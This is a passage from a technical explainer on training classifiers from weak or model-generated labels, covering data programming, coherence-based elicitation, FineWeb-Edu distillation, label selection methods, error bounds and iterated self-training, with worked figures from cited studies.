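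The label model then weighs the votes. If the first rule votes "yes" and the other two vote "no", and half of all items belong to the category, the odds of "yes" are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or about 0.96. The label is therefore a 49% probability of "yes", which the student can train on directly, whereas a majority vote would have recorded "no".

The method's weak point is its assumption that the rules are independent. If the first two rules are copies of each other, they always agree, and the formula gives both an accuracy of 100% however bad they are. Rules written by the same expert often look for similar clues, so this is a realistic danger. Data programming makes most sense when experts can state many different partial rules, or when the data cannot be sent to a large model.

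### Labels from a model's own consistency

A model can also produce labels without rules, human labels or help from a stronger model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a project led by Anthropic researchers, search for a set of labels that fit together according to the model itself. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives each possible set a score:

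score = α × predictability − contradictions

For each item, the program puts all the other labelled items in the prompt and records the log-probability that the model assigns to that item's label. The sum of these log-probabilities measures predictability. Contradictions are pairs of labels that cannot both be right, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The constant α sets the balance between the predictability and contradiction terms. Without the contradiction term, the search can give every item the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

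Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an item, assigns the label that is most probable under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the total score rises. It may also keep a label that lowers the score, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. The search can revisit items to correct early mistakes, and it needed two to four steps per item on average.

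Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
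| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The reference labels are correct answers, except in the third task, where each is one crowdworker's judgement. People were only about 60% accurate on the blog posts. ICM is most attractive for tasks like this, where the model can already produce more accurate labels than people can.

The kind of error mattered as well as the number. When Wen and colleagues randomly altered correct labels until they were only as accurate as the ICM labels, models trained on them did worse than models trained on the ICM labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why coherent labels can work: labels to which a pretrained model assigns high joint probability have a short description under that model, and preferring short descriptions protects against overfitting.

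The method also worked at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet model, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

ICM can only bring out a concept already natural to the model. When the hidden rule was to prefer poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. Simpler methods may achieve much of the gain. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that prompts containing examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples.

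*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the more worrying results for a universal classifier. It did not test ICM itself, but it included a method that needs less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels. When a prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. Labels can therefore be perfectly consistent with each other and still track something other than what the prompt asked about.

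Methods that used no true labels also did poorly when one category was rare. Canavan and colleagues trained methods on computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, then tested how well they ranked malicious commands above safe ones. None of the methods without true labels ranked a random malicious command above a random safe one more than 75% of the time. With the larger model, a probe trained on true labels for a much easier task did so 87% of the time. Even a few human labels from a related task may therefore help more than a more elaborate search for consistency.

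### Labelling a sample and training a small classifier

Running a large model over an entire web crawl is usually too expensive, so most pipelines use distillation. The large model labels a sample, and a small student model trained on those labels then labels the rest.

In FineWeb-Edu, a well-documented example, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 random pages from a single crawl on a scale of 0 to 5. The student was a small pretrained model that turns text into vectors, with a new layer on top to predict the score. Hugging Face trained only the new layer, using 410,000 of the pages and holding out the other 50,000 for validation. It then rounded the student's scores to whole numbers and kept pages that scored at least 3. Filtering the 15-trillion-token FineWeb corpus this way took 6,000 GPU-hours and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

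Hugging Face reports an F1 score of 82% at this threshold, but the published counts show that the student is worse than that at finding educational pages. Of the 46,867 test pages, Llama gave 4,339 a score of at least 3. The student flagged 3,513 pages, including 2,679 of Llama's, so its precision is 76%, its recall 62% and its F1 68%. For pages below the threshold, F1 is 97%. The average of the two F1 scores is 83%, so the reported figure probably averages both classes. Most of the disagreements are small, since the student gave a 2 to 96% of the pages it missed. All these figures are measured against Llama's scores, so they don't account for Llama's own mistakes.

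The filter was still useful. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 33% for one trained on the same amount of FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. The filter also raised the share of pages about education and history and lowered the share about business, entertainment and travel.

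A limited budget is probably better spent on the labeller than on the student. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, enlarging the student from 85 million to a billion parameters raised the final benchmark score by 0.7 points, while replacing the smallest labeller with the largest raised it by 3.3. The sampled pages can also be reused when a better labeller appears. NVIDIA, for example, trained another classifier on the FineWeb-Edu sample with labels from a different large model.

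Busa-Fekete and colleagues label documents without training a student. They group similar documents into a tree of clusters and have a large model label a few documents from each cluster as good or bad. If nearly all of them get the same label, the whole cluster gets it too. Otherwise, the program splits the cluster and repeats the process. The resulting data was better than data from the FineWeb-Edu filter, but the two methods used different labelling models, so it is unclear from this comparison which approach is better.

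### What labelling everything would cost

Essential AI reports that its 32-billion-parameter teacher labelled 1.4 documents per second on each GPU, while its student labelled about 70. The teacher labelled a sample of 104.6 million documents from a corpus of 23.6 billion.

| | Teacher labels everything | Teacher labels a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's GPU-hours | 4,700,000 | 21,000 |
| Student's GPU-hours | 0 | 93,000 |
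| Total | 4,700,000 | 114,000 |

Distillation takes about 1/41 as much compute as labelling the whole corpus with the teacher, leaving aside the comparatively small amount needed to train the student. Most of that compute goes to the student's pass over the corpus, so doubling the sample the teacher labels would add only 18% to the total. Essential AI found that a student trained on about a seventh as much text agreed with the reference models almost as well, so the sample could have been smaller.

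The student is faster only partly because it is smaller. Switching to a model with half a billion parameters made labelling 3.6 times faster. Shortening the average output from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times faster, and removing the instructions from the input made it a further 1.4 times faster.

Commercial prices lead to the same conclusion. *LittleLearner* estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million, and the original FineWeb is more than eleven times larger.

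### Labelling many attributes at once

If a corpus is labelled for only one category, labelling it for another requires a second pass. Essential AI tried to avoid this by labelling each document with twelve attributes, including subject, page type, reasoning depth, education level and technical correctness. A document can have two labels for an attribute if both fit. The company checked that the attributes overlapped little, because an attribute that always agreed with another would add work but no information.

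Combinations of these labels can replace many dedicated classifiers. To test this, people chose 42 web addresses where at least 90% of the pages were about mathematics. Selecting documents with the subject label "mathematics" found 98% of the pages from those addresses while keeping 0.5% of the crawl. A simple dedicated classifier had to keep 48% of the crawl to find as many. Pages from well-known mathematics sites may be easier to recognise than mathematics elsewhere, so recall across the whole web could be lower.

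Language models trained on the selected data had mixed results. A model trained on a science and engineering selection scored 34.5% on the relevant parts of MMLU, compared with 26.7% for one trained on FineWeb-Edu. On grade-school maths problems, a model trained on data selected with the labels alone scored 21.3%, compared with 26.4% for one trained on a specialised mathematics corpus.

The student's average loss of accuracy is small, but the change also varies widely between attributes. On random documents, the student's agreement with the reference models was 0.27 for errors in text extraction, compared with 0.74 for the teacher, but 0.72 for technical correctness, compared with the teacher's 0.52. Developers should therefore test each attribute they plan to use.

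Essential AI's student labels twelve attributes, but it is not a universal classifier. Essential AI fixed the labels in advance and trained the student without the instructions, so the student cannot take a new description. At the speeds Essential AI measured, keeping the instructions in the input would have increased the student's compute from 93,000 to about 129,000 GPU-hours.

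## Choosing which labels to train on

Some of the teacher's labels will be wrong, and checking them all would defeat the purpose of having a teacher. A developer can instead guess which labels are reliable and train only on those. Purity is the share of kept labels that are correct, and coverage is the share of items that keep a label. Stricter selection usually raises purity and lowers coverage.

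For random errors, a rule of thumb shows when the trade is worthwhile. If a share h of N labels is wrong, they teach a student about as much as

N × (1 − 2h)²

correct labels would. Suppose 30% of 10,000 labels are wrong, which makes them worth about 1,600 correct ones. A good selection rule might split them into 5,000 labels that are 10% wrong and 5,000 that are 50% wrong. The first half alone is worth 3,200. The second half is no better than coin flips, so discarding it costs nothing. But if the rule is poor and picks a half that is still 28% wrong, those labels are worth only about 970, and the developer should have kept everything.

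This calculation ignores which items the rule removes, and that often matters more.

### Confidence thresholds

The most common rule keeps the labels on which the teacher is most confident. The classifier in *Sem-Detect* (2026) estimates whether a human wrote a peer review, an AI wrote it, or an AI polished a human's text. Its confidence averaged 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, it classified 79% of the reviews, with 94.7% accuracy, and left the rest for people to check.

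Selecting labels by confidence does not always help. *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) trained small student models to predict where people are looking, using labels from larger models. Across several thresholds and two student sizes, selecting by confidence was never significantly better than selecting at random, and in two cases it was significantly worse.

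A threshold also can't remove errors that the teacher is confident about. If the teacher gives football tables a 99% probability of being mathematics, raising the threshold removes correct but less certain labels and leaves the football tables, which then make up a larger share of the training set. Such errors can reinforce themselves over several generations.

Filtering by confidence often removes the items the student most needs. *Fusing Conditional Submodular GAN and Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2023) points out that selecting the most certain labels does not guarantee that the remaining items are diverse or representative. *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLMs-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification* (2025) shows the effect on rare classes. A language model labelled patents and gave each label a trust score, and a student with 0.6 billion parameters trained on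 the labels above a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the F1 score over all labels together kept improving, but macro F1 fell at the strictest setting because the filter had removed moderately trusted examples of rare classes that were still useful. Larger students made up for much of this loss.

Hard items can be lost from the training set in the same way. *Pair-In, Pair-Out* (2026) trained a student language model on a teacher's outputs and varied how strictly it filtered the training questions for correct teacher answers. The student's average accuracy kept rising as the filter became stricter. However, the share of questions the student could solve in at least one of four attempts peaked at an intermediate strictness and then fell, because the filter had by then removed the hardest questions.

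*Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which language models decide whether merchant records match. One selection policy reached a purity of 99.47% but kept no negative examples, so a student could fit these labels by always answering "match". With a rare category, the danger is usually the reverse, because nearly all of the teacher's most confident labels will be "no". Ranking the "yes" and "no" labels separately and keeping a share of each avoids both problems, although this can still drop hard items within each group.

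### Agreement between models and between neighbours

Another option is to keep a label only if two teachers agree on it. If each is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of items and 99.7% of the agreed labels are correct.

Real models share many of their errors. The merchant-matching experiment, which had 2,000 items to label, applied a confidence threshold to each of two locally run language models, Muse and Gemma. It also tested Sonnet, which runs remotely.

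| Labeller | Labels kept | Purity | Wrong labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse alone | 1,850 | 94.81% | 96 |
| Gemma alone | 1,900 | 94.63% | 102 |
| Muse and Gemma agree | 1,633 | 96.88% | 51 |
| Sonnet alone | 1,983 | 96.57% | 68 |

Requiring Gemma's agreement removed 45 of Muse's wrong labels, along with 172 correct ones. Gemma agreed with the other 51 wrong labels, but would have agreed with only about five if the two models' errors were independent. By the rule of thumb, Muse's full set is equivalent to about 1,490 correct labels and the agreed set to about 1,440, so the selection would not help if the errors were random. It could still help if the wrong labels are systematic and do more damage than the formula assumes, or if people label the 367 items left over. A single stronger teacher labelled nearly everything, with almost the same share of correct labels.

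A pipeline can also measure agreement between the labels of similar items, which requires only one teacher. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, use a pretrained model to turn each text into a vector and find its 20 nearest neighbours. They count how many neighbours have a different label, giving closer ones more weight, and compare the count with what random labels would produce. They keep the items with the least disagreement in the training set.

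Lang and colleagues tried five ways of combining keyword rules to label Yelp reviews. For all five, this method found subsets with more accurate labels than selection by confidence did. Across their benchmark tasks, training on fewer labels improved the student's accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. However, they used a validation set with true labels to decide what fraction to keep.

As with expansion, this method catches isolated mistakes but misses the football tables, whose neighbours have the same wrong label. It also tends to reject items near the boundary of a category, since their neighbours have mixed labels even when every label is right.

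### Soft labels

A developer can keep uncertain items in the training set by using soft labels, which are probabilities like those that data programming produces. A related method keeps the firm labels but gives less weight to doubtful ones. With the right weights, every label that is more accurate than a coin flip adds some information, so difficult and rare items don't have to be discarded.

The right probabilities are hard to get. If a developer combines keyword rules by majority vote and only one rule fires, the vote is 100% "yes", even if that rule is right only 60% of the time. Lang and colleagues found that such scores were badly miscalibrated, meaning that they did not match how often the labels were correct. A small labelled sample can help correct them. If only 70% of the sampled items with scores near 0.9 belong to the category, the developer can replace 0.9 with 0.7. But this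 corrects only the average at each score, so it would not reveal a group of football tables with the same score as real mathematics. If the teacher's 99% score for football tables is left uncorrected, the soft label does as much harm as a firm one.

### Learning to predict which labels are right

Confidence and agreement use only the teacher's outputs. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, use the teacher's internal state instead. Their method has four steps:

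1. Run the teacher on source data that already has true labels, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Record the vector of numbers in the teacher's last layer at the final token of each answer.
3. Train a small network, the trust function, to predict from this vector whether the answer is right.
4. Run the teacher on the unlabelled target data, score its answers with the trust function, and train the student on those with the highest scores.

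This adds little computation, because the teacher computes the vector anyway. Which token the vector comes from makes a large difference. On chess puzzles, a trust function that used the vector from the answer's final token ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 96% of the time. Using the question's final token reduced this to 74%, so most of the useful signal depended on the answer, not just on the question's difficulty. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (Kato, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also trains a small classifier on a few labelled examples, but to judge a language model's reasoning.

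Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested trust functions on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and chess. With the smallest Qwen3 teachers, purity was 98% on multiple-choice questions and 95% on chess, but only 69% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. For the multiple-choice questions, they trained the trust function on MMLU and used it to select answers on five other benchmarks.

To measure what the student gains, they calculate recovery:

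recovery = (student − untrained student) / (student trained on true labels − untrained student)

The table gives the multiple-choice results for the largest student in each of two model families. One teacher had about one billion parameters and was 43% accurate, and the other had about 0.6 billion and was 53% accurate. A recovery of 100% means the weak labels were as useful as the same number of true ones. A reward model is trained to score the quality of answers.

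| How the training labels were chosen | Recovery, OLMo2 student (13 billion) | Recovery, Qwen3 student (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 12% | 87% |
| Teacher's confidence | 18% | 83% |
| Teacher's confidence, with five examples in its prompt | 55% | 93% |
| Agreement of two teachers | 39% | 75% |
| Reward model | 62% | 88% |
| Trust function | 96% | 101% |

For the Qwen3 student, selecting labels by plain confidence or by agreement was worse than selecting them at random. The trust function performed best for both students, but the set-up was somewhat favourable because each method could keep as many labels as the teacher had got right, up to 2,000. A developer without true labels would not know that number.

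Recovery was 89–93% on mathematics. On chess, it was 98–110% for the Qwen3 students but only 76–78% for the two larger OLMo2 students.

Trust functions also favour easy items. In the olympiad mathematics pool, the easiest of five difficulty bands held 12% of the problems but supplied 57% of those selected with the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher. The two hardest bands held 67% of the problems but supplied 12% of those selected, and only about ten of the 51 answers selected from these bands were right. The overall purity of 69% is therefore a poor guide to label quality on hard problems.

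### The chess chain

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used their method over several generations. The first teacher was the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which solved 6.9% of test puzzles after brief training on 10,000 labelled puzzles. Each student then became the teacher of a larger student, up to 14 billion parameters.

| Training labels | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
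| From the smallest teacher, random selection | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, random selection | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| From the smallest teacher, trust function | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, trust function | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| True labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

For the largest student, the chain added 4.1 points with the trust function and 1.0 without it. Most of the total improvement came from selecting labels, which added 6.0 points even when the smallest model was the only teacher.

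Surprisingly, a student trained on the teacher's labels can beat one trained on true labels. Most of the difference arises because the selected puzzles are better training material than random ones. In a further test of the single-step version, the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the true answers, and the largest student scored 43.6, nearly the same as with the teacher's moves. At this size, the advantage isn't explained by the selected puzzles being easier, since random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9. A small part of the advantage came from moves that the dataset marks as wrong but that are strong alternatives.

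The chain's results are encouraging, but the researchers tested it only on chess puzzles, which have enough labelled data to train trust functions along the way. Each student was also larger than its teacher, so the gains don't show that a model of fixed size could keep improving itself.

The method's main drawback is that it needs labelled source data. On chess, a trust function trained on 100 labelled puzzles ranked a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time, compared with 84% for 1,000 puzzles and 96% for 50,000. The source data can differ from the target data, but the task format has to stay the same. A trust function trained on chess ranked answers to multiple-choice questions correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A universal classifier keeps the same yes-or-no format when the category changes, which gives some reason to expect a trust function to transfer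 between categories. But moving from "is about monetary policy" to "contains a threat" is a bigger change than moving from one school science test to another, so the transfer still needs to be checked.

### Setting the threshold

Every score needs a cutoff, and a few checked labels can set one. Suppose a developer checks n randomly chosen labels that score above a certain threshold. With probability at least 1 − d, the true share of wrong labels above that threshold is at most

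observed noise + √(ln(1/d) / (2n))

If 4% of 500 checked labels are wrong and d is 0.05, the second term is √(3.00/1,000), or 5.5%, and the bound is about 9.5%. With 2,000 checked labels and the same observed noise, the bound would be 6.7%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues choose the lowest threshold whose bound is below a target, which keeps as many labels as possible. On chess, with a target of 10% noise and 3,000 checked puzzles, the chosen threshold kept 16% of the pool, and the noise on new puzzles was below 10%.

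The guarantee holds for one threshold fixed in advance. A developer who tries many and picks the best-looking one may end up with a threshold that passed by luck. Dividing d by the number of thresholds corrects for this. With 100 thresholds, the bound in the example rises from 9.5% to 12.7%. In the chess experiment, each of the 3,000 scores was a possible threshold. After the correction, the best bound was 15.1%, so none met the target. The published threshold therefore has the weaker guarantee. Trying only a handful of thresholds helps, and so does choosing the threshold on one part of the checked data and calculating the bound on another.

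Even a valid bound limits only the average error rate. If the 4% of labels that are wrong all fall on football tables, the student can still learn to mislabel football tables.

### Learning from two pools

All of these methods judge labels one at a time. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) instead uses the teacher's labels only to sort the items into two pools, one for items labelled "yes" and one for the rest. The method then requires knowing what share of each pool really belongs to the category, but not which items do.

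Suppose 80% of the "yes" pool and 30% of the "no" pool belong. A student flags 73% of the first pool and 30.5% of the second. If its recall r and false alarm rate f are the same in both pools, then

0.8r + 0.2f = 0.73

0.3r + 0.7f = 0.305

The only solution is a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The training procedure does the same calculation with the student's loss (the quantity that training minimises), combining the losses on the two pools so that the result equals, on average, the loss on correctly labelled data. When the pools contain 100% and 0% members, the procedure is ordinary supervised training.

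Some terms in the combination have a minus sign, so a large network can fit the training items until the estimated loss falls below zero. True loss can't be negative, so Asano and colleagues penalise negative estimates. After training, the student relabels every item, which gives two cleaner pools for the next round.

They ran five rounds on six tasks. Three were relatively easy: detecting fake news, satire in Romanian news, and unsafe chatbot answers. The three hard tasks were judging the sentiment of posts about COVID-19, whether a patent concerns green plastics, and whether a molecule binds strongly to a protein of the virus. Some of the first label sets were only about 55% or 60% accurate. They used as few as 50 true labels to estimate the shares. On the three hard tasks, the students became more accurate than the GPT-4o models that had supplied the first labels. Asking those models or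 the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to criticise and revise their own answers did not bring a similar improvement.

*LLM推定ラベルと弱教師あり学習による反復的アノテーション更新* (2025), a paper in Japanese by the same researchers, compares the method with ordinary training on the three easier tasks. Students trained as if the labels were correct became less accurate over the rounds, while the two-pool students improved in most cases. Estimating the shares from 50 or 100 true labels worked almost as well as calculating them from a fully labelled training set.

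The equations assume that members in the "yes" pool look like members in the "no" pool, and that the same is true of non-members. This holds when the teacher's errors are random. But if the teacher puts every football table in the "yes" pool, the non-members there differ from those in the "no" pool, and the student can't learn from the pools that football tables don't belong. The shares also have to be estimated separately for every category, so at 50 true labels per category, a universal classifier trained on 1,000 descriptions would need 50,000 of them.

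## Repeating the process over several generations

In the two-pool experiments by Asano and colleagues, some students improved over several rounds of relabelling and others got worse. Each round corrects some of the errors in the labels and adds new ones. A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows how these two effects can play out. If a generation corrects a share c of the errors it inherits and adds new error d, then

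new error = (1 − c) × old error + d

The error settles where corrections and additions cancel out, at d/c. With an initial error of 30% and d = 0.02, the outcome depends heavily on c:

| Generation | Error if c = 0.4 | Error if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 14% | 31.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 31.4% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 34.0% |
| Limit | 5% | 40% |

c will probably fall over the generations, because a student tends to correct the easy errors first. Suppose c is 0.4 for two rounds and then drops to 0.05. The error falls from 30% to 14% over those two rounds, then rises to 15.3% and 16.5% over the next two. A developer who saw the early gains and kept going would end up with a worse classifier than the one from generation 2.

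People repeat the process in three main ways. They retrain a model of the same size on its own labels, pass labels up a chain of larger and larger models, or move step by step to data that looks less and less like the original labelled examples. (Repeatedly filtering a corpus has a further effect, because each round also changes which documents remain.)

### Retraining a model of the same size

In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) worked out exactly how the error changes in a simple case. Each generation trains a linear model to predict a number from p features, using n examples, where n is smaller than p. Only the original labels contain noise. Each later generation labels fresh items with the previous model's predictions and fits those labels exactly.

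With fewer examples than features, many models fit the labels equally well. The training procedure picks the one with the smallest weights, which are zero in every direction the examples don't cover. Each student therefore keeps only part of its teacher's weights. This helps if the lost part was mostly noise and hurts if it was mostly signal.

Suppose the features have a large variance s in one direction and variance 1 in all others. The correct answer depends only on the high-variance direction, and r² measures how strongly. Let τ = p/n − 1, and let σ² be the variance of the noise in the original labels.

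Each fit keeps a fraction s/(s + τ) of the signal. After t rounds of retraining there have been t + 1 fits, including the original one, so the systematic error is

B(t) = r²s × (1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1))²

The noise points in random directions, and n random examples cover a share n/p of them, which equals 1/(1 + τ). Each retraining shrinks the random error by this factor. It also adds a little new error, because a finite sample distorts the signal slightly:

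V(t) = V(t−1)/(1 + τ) + τr² × s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2t+2)

The starting value V(0) is σ²/τ + τsr²/(s + τ)². The total risk, the average squared error on new items, is B(t) + V(t).

When r² = 1, s = 25, τ = 1 and σ² = 1, there are twice as many features as examples. Each fit then keeps 96% of the signal, and each retraining halves the inherited random error.

| Extra rounds | Systematic error | Random error | Total risk |
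|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

The risk is lowest after two extra rounds, which reduce it by 43%. After that, little noise is left to remove, while the loss of signal grows with every round. If the process continued forever, the model would predict zero for everything and its risk would be 25.

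The risk falls and then rises only because the signal lies in a stronger direction than most of the noise. If all directions are equally strong, either every round helps or every round hurts. With τ = 1, every round helps if r² is less than twice the noise variance.

When the correct answer depends on several directions, the weak ones lose their signal fastest. With τ = 1, a direction with variance 25 keeps 82% of its signal after five fits, but one with variance 2 keeps only 13%. If classifiers behave similarly, repeated self-training would preserve the obvious signs of a category but lose the subtle ones, and an overall accuracy figure could hide the loss.

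### Knowing when to stop

The best number of rounds depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know, such as the strength of the signal. Wu, Yang and Sun therefore propose a stopping rule that needs only the original noisy examples. It extends generalised cross-validation, which estimates a model's error on new data by taking its error on the training data and correcting for the fact that the model was fitted to that data.

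For each original example, the rule takes the difference between the noisy label and the current generation's prediction, then adds a multiple of the same difference for the original model. The multiple depends on how closely the original model could fit its training examples. The average of the squared results estimates the current generation's risk plus the noise variance. Since the noise variance is the same for every generation, the developer can keep the generation with the lowest average.

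The proof assumes that the noise in the original labels is random. If the labels came from a classifier that marks every football table as mathematics, the rule would count those labels as correct and favour a generation that repeated the mistake, a problem that an anchor set avoids.

The linear model also leaves out much of what happens in a real pipeline. Its features are fixed, whereas a neural network can learn new ones during training. Each generation trains on fresh items and keeps all their labels. If there are at least as many examples as features, each student is identical to its teacher, so retraining changes nothing. A small linear classifier could easily have that many examples when labels are cheap.

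Wu, Yang and Sun tested whether the pattern also occurs in neural networks by training ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 10,000 images with 40% of the labels corrupted at random. Each later generation started from scratch on new images labelled by the previous one. The test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds, then rose to 45.0%. With 80% of the labels corrupted, the error was still falling after four rounds. This fits the theory, since there was more noise to remove, but the corruption was again random.

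### Starting again from the original model

Too much training can also reduce accuracy within a single run. In *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with four billion parameters to solve maths problems, using a frozen copy of the same model as its teacher. Only the teacher could see a reference solution to each problem. The student's average accuracy on three competition benchmarks reached 22.2% after 140 training steps but fell to 9.1% after 200. By then, the student's predictions had moved far from the teacher's, which may have made the teacher's guidance misleading.

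The remedy was to stop training after 100 steps and use the resulting model, without reference solutions, to teach a fresh copy of the original. In the main evaluation, the original model scored 18.1%, the intermediate teacher 19.6% and the new student 24.0%. For a larger model with eight billion parameters, the corresponding scores were 18.7%, 20.2% and 22.0%. On coding, however, the larger model ended at 48.8%, almost the same as its starting score.

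These results are a reason to try training each generation from the original model instead of continuing to train the previous generation's model. They are weaker evidence for self-training in general, because the first stage relied on reference solutions.

### Self-training on two overlapping clusters

Wu, Yang and Sun's model predicts numbers. To study classification, theorists often use a Gaussian mixture, in which each of two classes forms a round cloud of points and the clouds may overlap. The classifier has to find the boundary between them.

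He, Yan and Tan (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Characterization of the Generalization Error for Iterative Semi-Supervised Learning*, analysed a basic form of self-training on such data. The first classifier learns a direction from a few labelled points, then labels new points by which side of the resulting boundary they fall on. Each later classifier learns a new direction from the previous one's labels and uses it to label fresh points. The correlation between the learned direction and the true one measures progress, from 0 for a useless direction to 1 for a perfect one.

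If the correlation starts above zero, each round increases it, given enough unlabelled points. For example, let the spread of each cloud be half the distance between their centres, and let the correlation start at 0.5. He and colleagues' formula then gives the following results for very large batches:

| Round | Correlation with the true direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 78% |
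| 2 | 0.94 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 84% |

The best possible accuracy is 84%, because the clouds overlap. If the correlation starts at −0.5, the same process drives it towards −1, and accuracy falls from 31% to 16%. Self-training sharpens whatever distinction the first classifier has roughly found, so the first labels need to be better than chance.

The example is favourable because the clouds match the categories the developer wants. If a pool of web pages instead splits most naturally into pages with and without tables, self-training may sharpen that distinction at the expense of the one the developer wanted.

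The main results of He and colleagues concern the gap between a classifier's loss on new data and its loss on training data. In simulations with ten labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones per round, the gap fell quickly and levelled off when the clouds overlapped little, but grew with each round when they overlapped a lot. Experiments on photographs showed the same contrast between easy pairs, such as horses and ships, and hard pairs, such as cats and dogs.

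Accuracy can improve even as the gap grows. In the Gaussian model, accuracy depends only on the learned direction, and with enough data that direction keeps improving even when the clouds overlap heavily. But the training loss measures agreement with the classifier's own labels, so it can make the classifier seem much better than it is. Developers therefore shouldn't use it to compare generations.

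Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, compared a few large updates with many small ones. With few rounds, it works best to train on confident, fairly firm labels and change the classifier a lot each time. With many rounds, soft labels and weak regularisation (limits on how freely a model can fit its data, such as a penalty on large weights) work better. Each small update then extracts a little information from the data while adding almost no noise. Takahashi derived these results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous but generally gives correct answers for this type of problem.

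Self-training performed almost as well as training on true labels when the two classes were about equally common. When one class was much rarer, self-training still improved on the initial classifier but performed much worse than training on true labels. Over many rounds, the classifier's weights became very large relative to its bias term, the constant that shifts the boundary towards one class. This moved the boundary towards the midpoint between the two classes, as if they were equally common, so the classifier assigned too many items to the rare class.

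Takahashi found that two changes together nearly closed this gap. One keeps the bias term fixed at its value in the initial classifier, and the other starts with soft labels and gradually makes them firmer. Fixing the bias term is easy to try for a universal classifier, which has many rare categories, but its benefit is limited by the accuracy of the initial classifier's estimate of how common each category is.

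### Passing labels up a chain of larger models

A larger student may know things from its pretraining that its teacher doesn't, so it can correct errors that a model of the same size would repeat. The best-known experiments on this are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used pretrained OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same larger model on correct labels. They then calculated

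gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 70%, and the student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the teacher's, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

Burns and colleagues also tested chains in which each model taught the next larger one, from the smallest through two intermediate sizes to the largest.

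| Task | Gap recovered without a chain | Effect of intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | More than 20% with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Substantial improvement, especially for the largest students |
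| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | No improvement |

The chain helped on chess because students there recovered less of the gap the larger they were relative to their teachers, and the chain replaced one large increase in size with several small ones. On the other tasks, a larger difference in size did not reduce recovery in this way, so there was less for a chain to improve. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chain with trust functions, tested on strategy games, also gained from intermediate models.

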